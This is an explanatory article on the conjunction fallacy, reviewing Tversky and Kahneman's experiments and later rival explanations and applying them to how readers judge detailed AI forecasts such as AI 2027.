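# Why detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are: the conjunction fallacy, the narrative fallacy and vivid AI forecasts

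## Why each added detail lowers the probability of a story

A scenario describes events that might follow one another in the future. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios to think about wars, markets and new technologies, and in recent years several groups have written long ones about artificial intelligence (AI). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which drew wide attention, tells the story of AI development from mid-2025 onwards, with dates, company revenues, a theft of software by China and two alternative endings.

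A scenario is a conjunction of events, so it can't be more probable than any one of them. People's intuitions often break this rule. A detailed story can seem more likely than a shorter version of the same story, although it never is. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called a conjunction error. When the error is a real mistake in reasoning, and not just a misreading of the question, it is a conjunction fallacy, a term the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) introduced in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

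### The conjunction rule

Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, or than B alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conjunction Fallacy*, asks the reader to imagine 100,000 people who all fit one description. Every accountant in this group who plays jazz is also one of its jazz players, so however many accountants there are, those who play jazz cannot outnumber all the jazz players.

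The same picture works for possible futures. A large circle contains all the futures in which a government seizes control of an AI company before 2030. A smaller circle inside it contains the futures in which the government does so because a foreign state has stolen the company's software. Mentioning the theft may make the seizure much easier to understand, but it excludes every future in which the government acts for some other reason.

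This holds even if the two events are not independent, that is, even if one changes the chance of the other. Suppose the theft and the seizure each have a probability of 20%. If they are independent, the chance of both is 20% of 20%, or 4%. If instead a theft would lead to a seizure nine times in ten, the chance of both is 18%. Readers are therefore right to find a connected story more believable than the same number of unconnected events. But 18% is still less than the 20% chance of the theft alone. A connection between two events can bring the probability of both close to that of the less likely event, but never above it. Adding a detail leaves the probability of a story unchanged only if the detail is already certain given the rest of the story.

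Tversky and Kahneman argue that the conjunction rule applies to events that happen only once, as well as to dice and coins, because it concerns the relation between two judgments, whatever the correct value of either. Their example is a stranger in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he has never married plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed, even though he is one particular man and not a random draw. They add that the rule also holds in several rival theories of uncertain belief, so rejecting standard probability theory does not by itself justify breaking it.

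### Multiplying along the chain

The conjunction rule gives the direction of the effect. Its size comes from the chain rule, which for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

"P(B given A)" is the probability of B in the futures where A has happened. Each new event therefore keeps only a fraction of the probability that remained after the earlier ones. Suppose a story has five details, each 80% likely given the ones before. The story's probability is 80% after one detail, 64% after two, then 51%, 41% and finally about 33%. A reader can be right that each detail is likely given the earlier ones, and the whole story will still probably not happen. For the whole story to be 80% likely, each detail would have to be nearly 96% likely given the ones before.

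Long stories are less likely to be entirely true, even when they are careful. If each of twenty details is 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty are true is about 36%. A month-by-month forecast can easily contain a hundred checkable statements, many of them far less than 95% likely.

### Outcomes that can come about in several ways

Adding alternatives with "or" can raise a probability but never lower it. An outcome that can come about by several routes is at least as probable as the most likely one. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a probability of 10%. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the outcome has a probability of about 27%. If the routes were not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 10%, if all three always occur together, to 30%, if no two can occur together.

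People tend to misjudge both structures. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet, with a 48% chance of winning, was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most people preferred it to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the 50% bet to one with a 52% chance, which was on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of a single draw (90% or 10%) and adjust too little. This would make chains of "and" look too likely and collections of "or" look too unlikely, so people would overestimate the chance that a plan succeeds and underestimate the chance that some part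 of a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, fails.

Both rules apply at once to anyone who writes a scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained the difficulty on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026). Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary will happen, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include such an event. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in three years is about two in three. A story built entirely from the most probable steps can therefore be improbable, and in this case misleadingly calm. Lifland thought his team had probably included too few strange events, but recognised that any particular one they chose would have been very unlikely and that critics could have singled it out.

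### Four things that readers confuse

The probability of the exact story is the chance that everything in it happens as written. For any long scenario this is tiny, and the writers usually know it. Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that *AI 2027* was the future that seemed most likely to his team, and that the real one would probably be quite different in many ways. These statements are consistent because the most likely of ten thousand possible stories may have a probability of well under 1% and still be more likely than any of the others. Even a single detail can be unlikely. The team had to give its fictional AI specific goals, and Lifland told AXRP that they had given the goals they picked a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.

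The core claim is the broad outcome that the story is taken to support, without the story's details. Kokotajlo and colleagues open with such a claim, that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. Many different stories would make this true, including stories with no Chinese theft and no crisis in 2027, and the probability of the core claim is the sum over all of them. *Burdensome details*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, says that a writer needs evidence to pin down each added detail, whereas details the writer leaves open "can be summed over". The exact story is one way for the core claim to come true, so the core claim is at least as probable as the story, and usually much more probable.

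The probability of a detailed story can even fall while the probability of its central prediction rises, as happened with *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI models scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, so the story taken exactly as written was already false. Across all its numerical predictions, they found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%, while most of the qualitative predictions were holding up. Then in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This sharp move towards earlier dates rested mainly on new evidence that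 AI was already speeding up AI research. One can accept or reject the estimate without having a view on the plot of *AI 2027*.

Dates cause a similar confusion. The year in the title was the single year the authors thought most likely, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, told readers in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, to treat the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Someone who took it to mean "probably by the end of 2027" therefore assumed more confidence than the authors had at the time.

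Plausibility is how readily a reader accepts a story as something that could happen. It has no fixed relation to probability, since a story can be believable at every point and still have a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The team describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and says that it is plausible enough to aim for. They are claiming that the world could follow this path, which is a much weaker claim than that it probably will.

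An improbable scenario can still be useful for planning. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five AI futures, from a new slump in the field to an explosion of machine intelligence, so that policy-makers can test a policy against very different conditions. Precision is also valuable. Tversky and Kahneman point out that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a better forecast than "between 3% and 12%". The narrower range is less likely to turn out right, but it tells people more if it is true. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that scenarios can be highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

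### How psychologists test such judgments

Much of the research on why a longer story can seem more likely starts from two mental shortcuts. Representativeness is judging how likely something is by how well it matches a type or a mental model. Availability is judging likelihood by how easily instances or images come to mind. Both are often good guides, because common things tend to be typical and easy to recall. But neither follows the rule that a story with an added detail can be true only in cases where the shorter story is also true. The detail can make the story seem more likely by improving the match or bringing an example to mind, even though it can't raise the story's probability.

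People can judge a more specific category to be more common even when no story is involved. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. A second group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth place, so the second number must be at least as large as the first. Yet the median estimates were 13.4 for the "-ing" words and 4.7 for the others, because words ending in "-ing" are much easier to think of.

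This was a between-subjects test, in which one group judges the narrower or more detailed version and another group judges the plain one. In a within-subjects test, the same person judges both. Psychologists have tested the best-known conjunction problem, about a woman named Linda, both ways. When two groups give conflicting answers, the conflict is between their averages, and no single person has contradicted herself. An error is more striking when one person sees both statements, because she has a fair chance to notice that one includes the other. But seeing them together may also lead her to read the plain statement "A" as "A without B", in which case her answer breaks no rule of probability.

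Judgments are coherent if they obey the rules of probability among themselves, and calibrated if they match events, so that about 70% of the things a person calls 70% likely happen. Tests like the word experiment detect incoherence, and we can see that the estimates of 13.4 and 4.7 are incoherent without counting the words in a novel. This makes the conjunction rule very useful in research on forecasts, where the true probabilities are unknown and perhaps unknowable.

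Coherence alone does not make a forecaster good. A gambler who thinks tails is more likely after every run of heads can have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be wrong about the coin. Checking calibration requires many forecasts and a record of what happened. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, it fell outside in about 30% of cases. Incoherence, however, does rule out good calibration. If a forecaster gave "A" 30% and "A and B" 40% in a hundred similar cases, the two numbers could not both match how often the events happened, because A happens whenever A and B both happen.

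Someone who reads a month-by-month forecast is in the position of the group that sees only the detailed version. Tversky and Kahneman thought between-subjects tests gave a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning because people outside the laboratory seldom see the shorter statement next to the longer one. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* has a vivid sense of how one future might go, but has probably not been asked how likely the outcome seemed without the story. If the details make the core claim feel more likely, the reader's estimate of it will be too high. A reader who rejects the core claim because one dated prediction failed makes the opposite mistake.

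## How a good match makes a combination seem more probable

Tversky and Kahneman traced the conjunction error to judgments that people make automatically, which they called natural assessments. Readers notice at once how well a description of a person fits a familiar type, or whether one event could have caused another. One of their examples is the remark that Woody Allen's aunt had hoped he would be a dentist. It is mildly funny because readers compare Allen with their idea of a dentist without being asked.

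Probability is much harder to assess than fit, so people who have to give a probability often rely on their impression of fit instead. Some may use it deliberately as a way of estimating. Others may start from it and adjust too little, or not notice that fit and probability are different.

Sometimes, though, people recognize that the trait that better fits a stereotype is the less common one. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which was more representative of a Hollywood actress, 65% chose being divorced more than four times over voting Democratic. But 83% of another group thought that more actresses voted Democratic.

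### Linda and Bill

In the best-known conjunction problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then see eight statements about her present life. One is that she is a bank teller, another that she is active in the feminist movement, and a third that she is both. The other five, such as that she teaches in an elementary school, are filler. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller.

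They built a second problem the same way, about a man called Bill. He is intelligent but unimaginative and rather lifeless, and he was good at mathematics at school. He sounds like an accountant and not at all like someone who plays jazz. The combined statement is that he is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby.

Tversky and Kahneman first asked 88 students how closely Linda and Bill resembled the typical member of each group. For Linda, 85% ranked the feminist first, the feminist bank teller next and the bank teller last. For Bill, 87% gave the corresponding order. These answers are reasonable because an added detail can improve a resemblance. If one drawing of a face has eyebrows, adding eyebrows to another makes the two look more alike.

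Other participants ranked the same statements by probability, and most gave the same order. The table shows how many ranked the combination above its less likely part (bank teller for Linda, jazz player for Bill).

| Participants | Bill | Linda |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no background in statistics | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students with at least one statistics course | 86% | 90% |
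| Doctoral students with several advanced courses in probability and decision theory | 83% | 85% |

The average rankings by probability and by resemblance were almost identical, with correlations of 0.96 for Bill and 0.98 for Linda. A correlation can't show that one judgment produced the other, but Tversky and Kahneman also found that the error depended on the description. When they introduced Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller below both the bank teller and the feminist.

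The participants in the table each saw both critical statements (a within-subjects test), but these were mixed with six others, and nothing drew attention to how they were related. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a between-subjects version, in which each list contained either the combination or its separate parts. They had expected people who saw both statements to notice the overlap and do better. But in both versions, the undergraduates gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" an average rank of 4.4, where 1 meant most probable.

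### When the overlap is in plain view

Tversky and Kahneman then made the relation between the statements more and more obvious, through what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations". They gave 142 undergraduates only the two critical statements and asked which was more probable, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. When another group rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% rated the combination higher. Tversky and Kahneman used the scale in case people had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Psychologists still disagree about how participants understand such questions.

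They also wrote out an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, while some bank tellers are not feminists. The other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Of 58 students, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

In another version, the plain statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the combination more likely, and 16% rated it less likely. When Tversky and Kahneman gave the different versions to separate groups, the average rating was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for "feminist bank teller". The first two mean the same thing, since "whether or not" excludes nobody. Mentioning feminism made the statement seem more likely, and asserting it raised the rating further.

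Two changes made the error less common. When students had to choose which statement to bet on for a possible $10, the share making the error fell to 56%, perhaps because a bet makes people think about how they could lose. The share fell to 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the statements on the nine-point scale. So statistical training helped when the question made the overlap obvious, though it had made little difference with the longer list.

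Interviews suggested that trained and untrained students alike usually noticed that one statement included the other, but that the untrained ones did not see that this determined which was more probable. One untrained student accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Training seems to have taught students when to overrule their impression of fit, without weakening that impression.

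Knowing the subject did little to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave medical problems to 103 practising internists. In one, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an atypical symptom as more likely than the atypical symptom alone. The instructions reminded them that a patient could have several of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had read the question that way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group of physicians their own errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

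People also make this error on problems that don't involve a stereotype or a diagnosis. In October 1980, soon after the tennis player Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Losing a set did not fit their picture of Borg, and adding the victory made the outcome fit better. Professional forecasters made similar errors about international politics in 1982.

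### Details that supply a cause or a motive

In the Linda problem, the added detail that she is a feminist fits her description but doesn't explain why she would work in a bank, and the two stereotypes even clash a little. Tversky and Kahneman found that a detail can also make an outcome seem more probable by explaining it, even if the detail matches no description.

They told 115 students that a Mr F. had been chosen at random from a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. They then asked whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Although the students knew nothing about Mr F. that could suggest his age, 58% chose the second answer.

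To test whether the link between age and heart attacks caused the error, Tversky and Kahneman divided the facts between two unrelated men. The longer statement became that Mr F. had had a heart attack and Mr G. was over 55. Each fact was as likely as before, but one no longer helped to explain the other, and the share of people making the error fell to 29%. The link therefore seems to account for about half of the errors in the original problem.

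People probably mix up two quantities. The share of men over 55 who have had a heart attack is higher than the share of all men who have. But the share of all men who are both over 55 and have had a heart attack must be lower than the share who have had one. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people naturally judge how strongly a cause, such as age, leads to an effect, such as a heart attack, and that this high estimate raises their estimate of how likely the two are to occur together.

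If so, stronger causal links should produce more errors. Crisp-Bright and Feeney tested this in *Causal conjunction fallacies* and found that people made the most errors when the link between two events was strong, fewer when it was weak, and the fewest when there was no link. In a second experiment, participants made more errors about strongly linked events, but not weakly linked ones, when they had to hold something in memory while answering. This suggests that resisting a convincing causal story takes mental effort.

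Motives work in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman described John P., a meek, somewhat secretive owner of an import-export company who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation. They asked 171 students to rank four possible conclusions of the investigation. One was that he had killed one of his employees, and half the students read a version that added "to prevent him from talking to the police".

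The version with the motive excludes killings out of revenge or in self-defence, yet students ranked it as more likely, with an average rank of 2.90 against 3.17 (lower means more likely). This difference is small, but it is clearer in comparison with another item on the list. Only 23% of students thought Mr P. was more likely to have committed the plain killing than to be a drug addict, while 50% thought this when the killing had a motive.

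From several problems of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an action if it explains the action well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not obvious. Stating an obvious motive adds little because it already affects how people judge the action alone, while an unexpected motive gives them a reason they had not thought of. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an attorney who fills a gap in the evidence with a guess about the motive may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, although the guess can only make the full account less probable.

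### Dice and words

One might suspect that the error comes from an unusual reading of "probable" or "and". Tversky and Kahneman therefore designed a bet in which neither word appeared. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students chose one of three sequences of greens (G) and reds (R) and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
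3. GRRRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front. Whenever GRGRRR comes up, RGRRR does too, so a bet on RGRRR wins every time a bet on GRGRRR would, and in some other cases. The chance of winning is about one in eight with RGRRR and one in twelve with GRGRRR. Even so, 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose GRGRRR, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet.

The extra green makes GRGRRR look more like the product of a mostly green die. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 50 other people how well the sequences represented the die, 88% ranked GRGRRR first. But this error was easier to correct than the one about Linda. When another group of students read arguments for both answers, 76% picked the right one. Tversky and Kahneman thought the game of chance and the bet encouraged people to consider when each choice would pay off.

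People can make the same error without relying on resemblance, because examples of the narrower category are easier to think of. That was Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for the estimates of seven-letter words in a novel. To check it, they gave students 60 seconds to list words that either ended in "-ing" or had "n" in the sixth place. The students listed an average of 6.4 words of the first kind and 2.9 of the second. Estimates for words ending in "-ly" showed the same error, with a median of 8.8, compared with 4.4 for words with "l" in the sixth place.

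### Later tests, and how common the error is

The Linda result has held up well. Toubia, Gui and colleagues repeated it in a survey of 2,058 people in the United States (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025). Each person rated only one of the two statements, on a six-point scale where 2 meant "very improbable", 3 "somewhat probable" and 4 "moderately probable". The average rating was 2.43 for "bank teller" and 3.38 for "feminist bank teller". When the same people rated the same statement again about three weeks later, the averages were 2.52 and 3.35. The difference was large and stable in a broad sample, but because nobody saw both statements, we can't tell from these ratings what share of people would make the error.

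Other problems from 1983 have replicated less consistently. Ludwin-Peery (2020) retested several in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, with analyses registered in advance. The problems about Linda, Bill, heart attacks and dice all produced reliable errors, but one about a college runner did not. In 1983, 76% of students had ranked the combination of a fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes as more likely than one of those two events. In both of Ludwin-Peery's retests, people on average correctly rated the combination as less likely.

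Ludwin-Peery also asked whether all these errors have the same cause. If they do, people who make large errors on one problem should tend to make them on others. In the first two studies, of 100 people each, there was almost no sign of this. In a third, with 200 students, answers to two very similar health problems had a correlation of 0.71, but answers to the Bill and Linda problems had a correlation of only 0.26. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that adults who made more errors in judging people also made more in a game with poker chips, but asking participants to think aloud reduced only the errors about people. Resemblance explains the Linda problem well, but it may not explain every conjunction error.

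These experiments also don't measure how often people make such errors in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, so the results were not an unbiased estimate of how common the errors are. Small changes in wording, such as asking for a number of people instead of a percentage, can also make the errors much rarer. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on random noise in probability judgments, puts the usual rate at about 50% or lower once experimenters remove features that inflate it. But according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on number sense and probability judgment, the error does not seem to become rarer when experimenters choose questions that are representative of those people meet in ordinary life.

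The rate of conjunction errors can also understate the bias behind them. Tversky and Kahneman saw the error as an extreme symptom of a general tendency to overestimate how likely something is when it fits well or comes easily to mind. Suppose a reader gives a detailed scenario a probability of 10% and its outcome alone 12%. These answers obey the conjunction rule, but if the scenario's true probability is one in a thousand, the reader has overestimated it a hundredfold.

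## Rival explanations of the conjunction error

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, that people asked about probability answer by judging fit, can't account for every conjunction error. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, describe an experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which participants judged how many eyes aliens on imaginary planets had and what colour their hair was. Participants knew nothing about the planets, so they had no stereotype to match. Yet they made conjunction errors as often as on problems like Linda's, once the experimenters had matched the probabilities of the separate events.

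Psychologists have proposed several other causes. They disagree about whether people make a mistake at all and, if so, what the mistake is.

### Misunderstanding the question

Participants' answers may not be errors if they think the question means something else. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, noted that listeners normally assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. The description of Linda is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, because "bank teller" must be at least as probable as "feminist bank teller" whoever Linda is. Participants who expect the description to matter will therefore look for another meaning. Dictionaries offer several, including "plausible" and "credible", and on those meanings it is reasonable to prefer "feminist bank teller".

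Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them ranked the combination above "bank teller". The students then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 students who had broken the conjunction rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase.

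In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group. This gave the description a purpose and gave students a reason to think that the next question, about probability, required a different judgment. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer had no explanation for this larger drop.

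Some people may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people how they had understood the statement. Of the 32 who had broken the rule, only 16 had taken "bank teller" to include both feminists and non-feminists. By that count, the true error rate was 26%, not 52%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed this and similar studies and found estimates that 20% to 50% of participants read the statement more narrowly.

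Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered earlier criticism from Gigerenzer. He had pointed out that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, and argued that it would be foolish to call a judgment about one woman a fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky replied that any particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call it a mistake to deny this.

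They also ran an experiment that seems to rule out both misreadings. They asked students to suppose that 1,000 women fitted Linda's description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and another how many were bank tellers and active feminists. The question did not use the word "probable", and because each of these groups saw only one category, nobody had a reason to think that "bank tellers" excluded feminists. The median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. In a third group, which estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people estimate such numbers by resemblance, then correct their answers if they notice that one category contains the other.

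Hertwig and Gigerenzer are wary of using separate groups to test whether people are consistent. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a trial can show one drug is better than another even though no patient has taken both. They seem right, since two groups of similar people, each asked one of the questions, gave inconsistent answers.

Later experimenters let people compare the statements but tried to prevent misreadings. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, asked people to bet on clearly worded statements, and errors were as frequent as without the bets. "And" can also be ambiguous, since a party for "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, therefore reminded participants that they would win a bet on "A and B" only if both events happened, but errors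 were still frequent.

Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, instead added "A and not B" to the list of options, so that it made little sense to read plain "A" as "A and not B". According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of this debate, the change made errors less frequent but still common. The review concludes that misreadings somewhat inflated the original error rates, but a carefully worded problem can still produce errors in more than half of judgments.

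### Averaging instead of multiplying

People who understand the question may still combine the probabilities wrongly. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed that people take a weighted average of the two separate probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. If A is the less likely event, then

estimate for "A and B" = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B),

where the weight w is between 0.5 and 1. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist. If w is 0.7, the estimate for both is 7% plus 24%, or 31%. The correct answer can't be more than 10%.

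Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because a weighted average of two different numbers is always higher than the lower one. Someone who averages will therefore break the conjunction rule whenever the two events aren't equally likely.

People's estimates often do look like averages. Costello and Watts reanalysed an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon in which participants judged many pairs of events. For one pair, the average estimates were 84% for one event, 21% for the other and 42% for both happening. A weighted average of the first two figures, with two-thirds of the weight on the less likely event, is exactly 42%.

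Averaging may even be a sensible habit. Sundh and Denrell note in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that when people know the separate probabilities only roughly, a weighted average of them correlates better with the true probability of the combination than their product does. Averaging can therefore help people tell more likely combinations from less likely ones, even if it makes nearly all of them look too likely. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) suggest that many biases in probability judgment come mainly from this tendency to add information together, and less from shortcuts such as judging by similarity.

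The main problem with the averaging explanation is that people obey the conjunction rule more often than it predicts. If people average the probabilities of the parts, and random variation moves their estimates up as often as down, at least half of the judgments about any pair should be errors. But in Fisk and Pidgeon's data, the rate at which people judged the combination more likely than one of its parts ranged from 7% to 84%. The table gives the average rates for three kinds of pair.

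| Pair of events | Combination judged more likely than one part | Combination judged more likely than both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 36.5% | 19.3% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 61.2% | 2.9% |
| Both unlikely | 29.7% | 4.9% |

The average of two numbers must lie between them. But for one pair of unlikely events, which participants put at 24% and 17%, the mean estimate for the combination was 8%. The cases in the last column of the table, where the combination was rated more likely than both events, are also a problem. Random variation could explain some of them, particularly when two likely events have similar probabilities, so that their average is close to both.

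An average of the separate probabilities also doesn't depend on whether the events are connected. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a heart attack in one man and an age over 55 in another, unrelated man, the error rate halved, although the separate probabilities, and so any average of them, stayed the same.

### Sound reasoning with random errors

Costello and Watts suggest that people reason about probability correctly, but with random errors along the way. In the original version of their model, in *Surprisingly Rational*, a person draws a sample of episodes from memory, counts those in which an event happened, and divides by the size of the sample. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading the episode, either by counting one without the event or by missing one with it. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

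(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d.

If d is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a true probability of 95% gets 86%. The misreadings are random, but they pull average estimates towards 50%.

Individual estimates vary around these averages. If B nearly always happens when A does, "A" and "A and B" have almost the same probability, so random variation alone will make the estimate for "A and B" higher almost half the time. This explains why a causal link produces more errors. Because age and heart attacks are linked, the probability of being older and having a heart attack is closer to the probability of having a heart attack.

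In this version of the model, however, the combination can never have the higher estimate on average, so the error rate can't exceed 50%. It is well over 80% in the standard Linda problem. Costello and Watts therefore added a second assumption, that people misread combinations slightly more often, because checking an episode for two things gives them more chances to go wrong. If the extra chance of misreading is e, the average estimate for a combination becomes

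(1 − 2(d + e)) × P(A and B) + d + e.

They found that d = 0.05 and e = 0.04 best fitted an experiment in which people judged the proportions of coloured shapes. Suppose that A has a probability of 10% and "A and B" has a probability of 8%. With these values of d and e, the average estimates are 14% for A and nearly 16% for the combination, so most people will make the error. Under the model, most people can make the error only if the combination is less than 50% likely and nearly as probable as A.

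One piece of evidence comes from a law of probability in which the noise should largely cancel out:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

When 83 people estimated the chances of various kinds of weather in Ireland, the two sides differed by less than one percentage point on average. The averaging model also predicts a difference of zero. But the small differences for particular pairs of events followed a pattern that Costello and Watts's model predicts. As far as they could see, the averaging model does not predict this pattern.

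Costello and Watts also simulated Fisk and Pidgeon's experiment and got error rates that correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. The program set the true probability of each of the 29 combinations to get the best fit, within the limits of probability theory, which makes the correlation less impressive. They say themselves that the simulation shows their model can match the results, not that it predicts them. The simulation also produced too few of the most extreme errors, in which a combination is judged more likely than both its parts. These occurred in 9.1% of cases among participants and 1.5% in the simulation.

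In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain the pull towards 50% without assuming any misreading. They suggest that people estimate a probability from a small mental sample of cases. Small samples often give extreme results, such as none out of five, so people moderate the result with a prior, a general expectation about probabilities. Suppose someone imagines eight cases and the event happens in one. A simple prior works like adding one case in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. The estimate becomes 2 out of 10, or 20%, instead of 12.5%. The noise formula with d = 0.1 gives the same answer.

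The two models make equivalent predictions about people's average judgments of single events and of combinations with "and" or "or". They differ on conditional probabilities (the chance of one event given another), and in two experiments Zhu and colleagues found that their model predicted people's average judgments of these better. Like the noise model, their model needs an extra assumption to explain error rates above one half. For example, people might imagine fewer cases when they judge a combination, which would give the prior more influence.

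### Mistaking support for probability

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, developed the idea that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was before. One common measure of support, which matches people's intuitive judgments well, is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)].

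Support is different from probability. A woman with a degree in violin performance is much more likely than other people to give music lessons. Her degree is no evidence that she owns an umbrella, but she is still more likely to own one than to give lessons, because almost everyone owns one.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo used this example in an experiment that the review of the debate describes. They told participants that a person called O. had a degree in violin performance and asked which of three statements was most probable:

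1. O. is an expert mountaineer.
2. O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
3. O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

The first option is correct because it includes both of the others. Of the participants who chose a combination, 83% chose the one with music lessons and 17% the one with the umbrella, although most people judged owning an umbrella more probable than giving music lessons. Results were similar for a problem about a Swiss person, where 79% of the errors were "Swiss and can ski" and 21% were "Swiss and has a driving license".

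Neither averaging nor noise explains this well. The umbrella is more probable than the music lessons, so it would raise an average more. Adding it also barely lowers the probability of the statement about mountaineering, which is when random noise should produce the most errors. In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) used recent experiments to challenge Costello and Watts's model. They added that even if noise did cause the errors, people's judgments would still be systematically biased.

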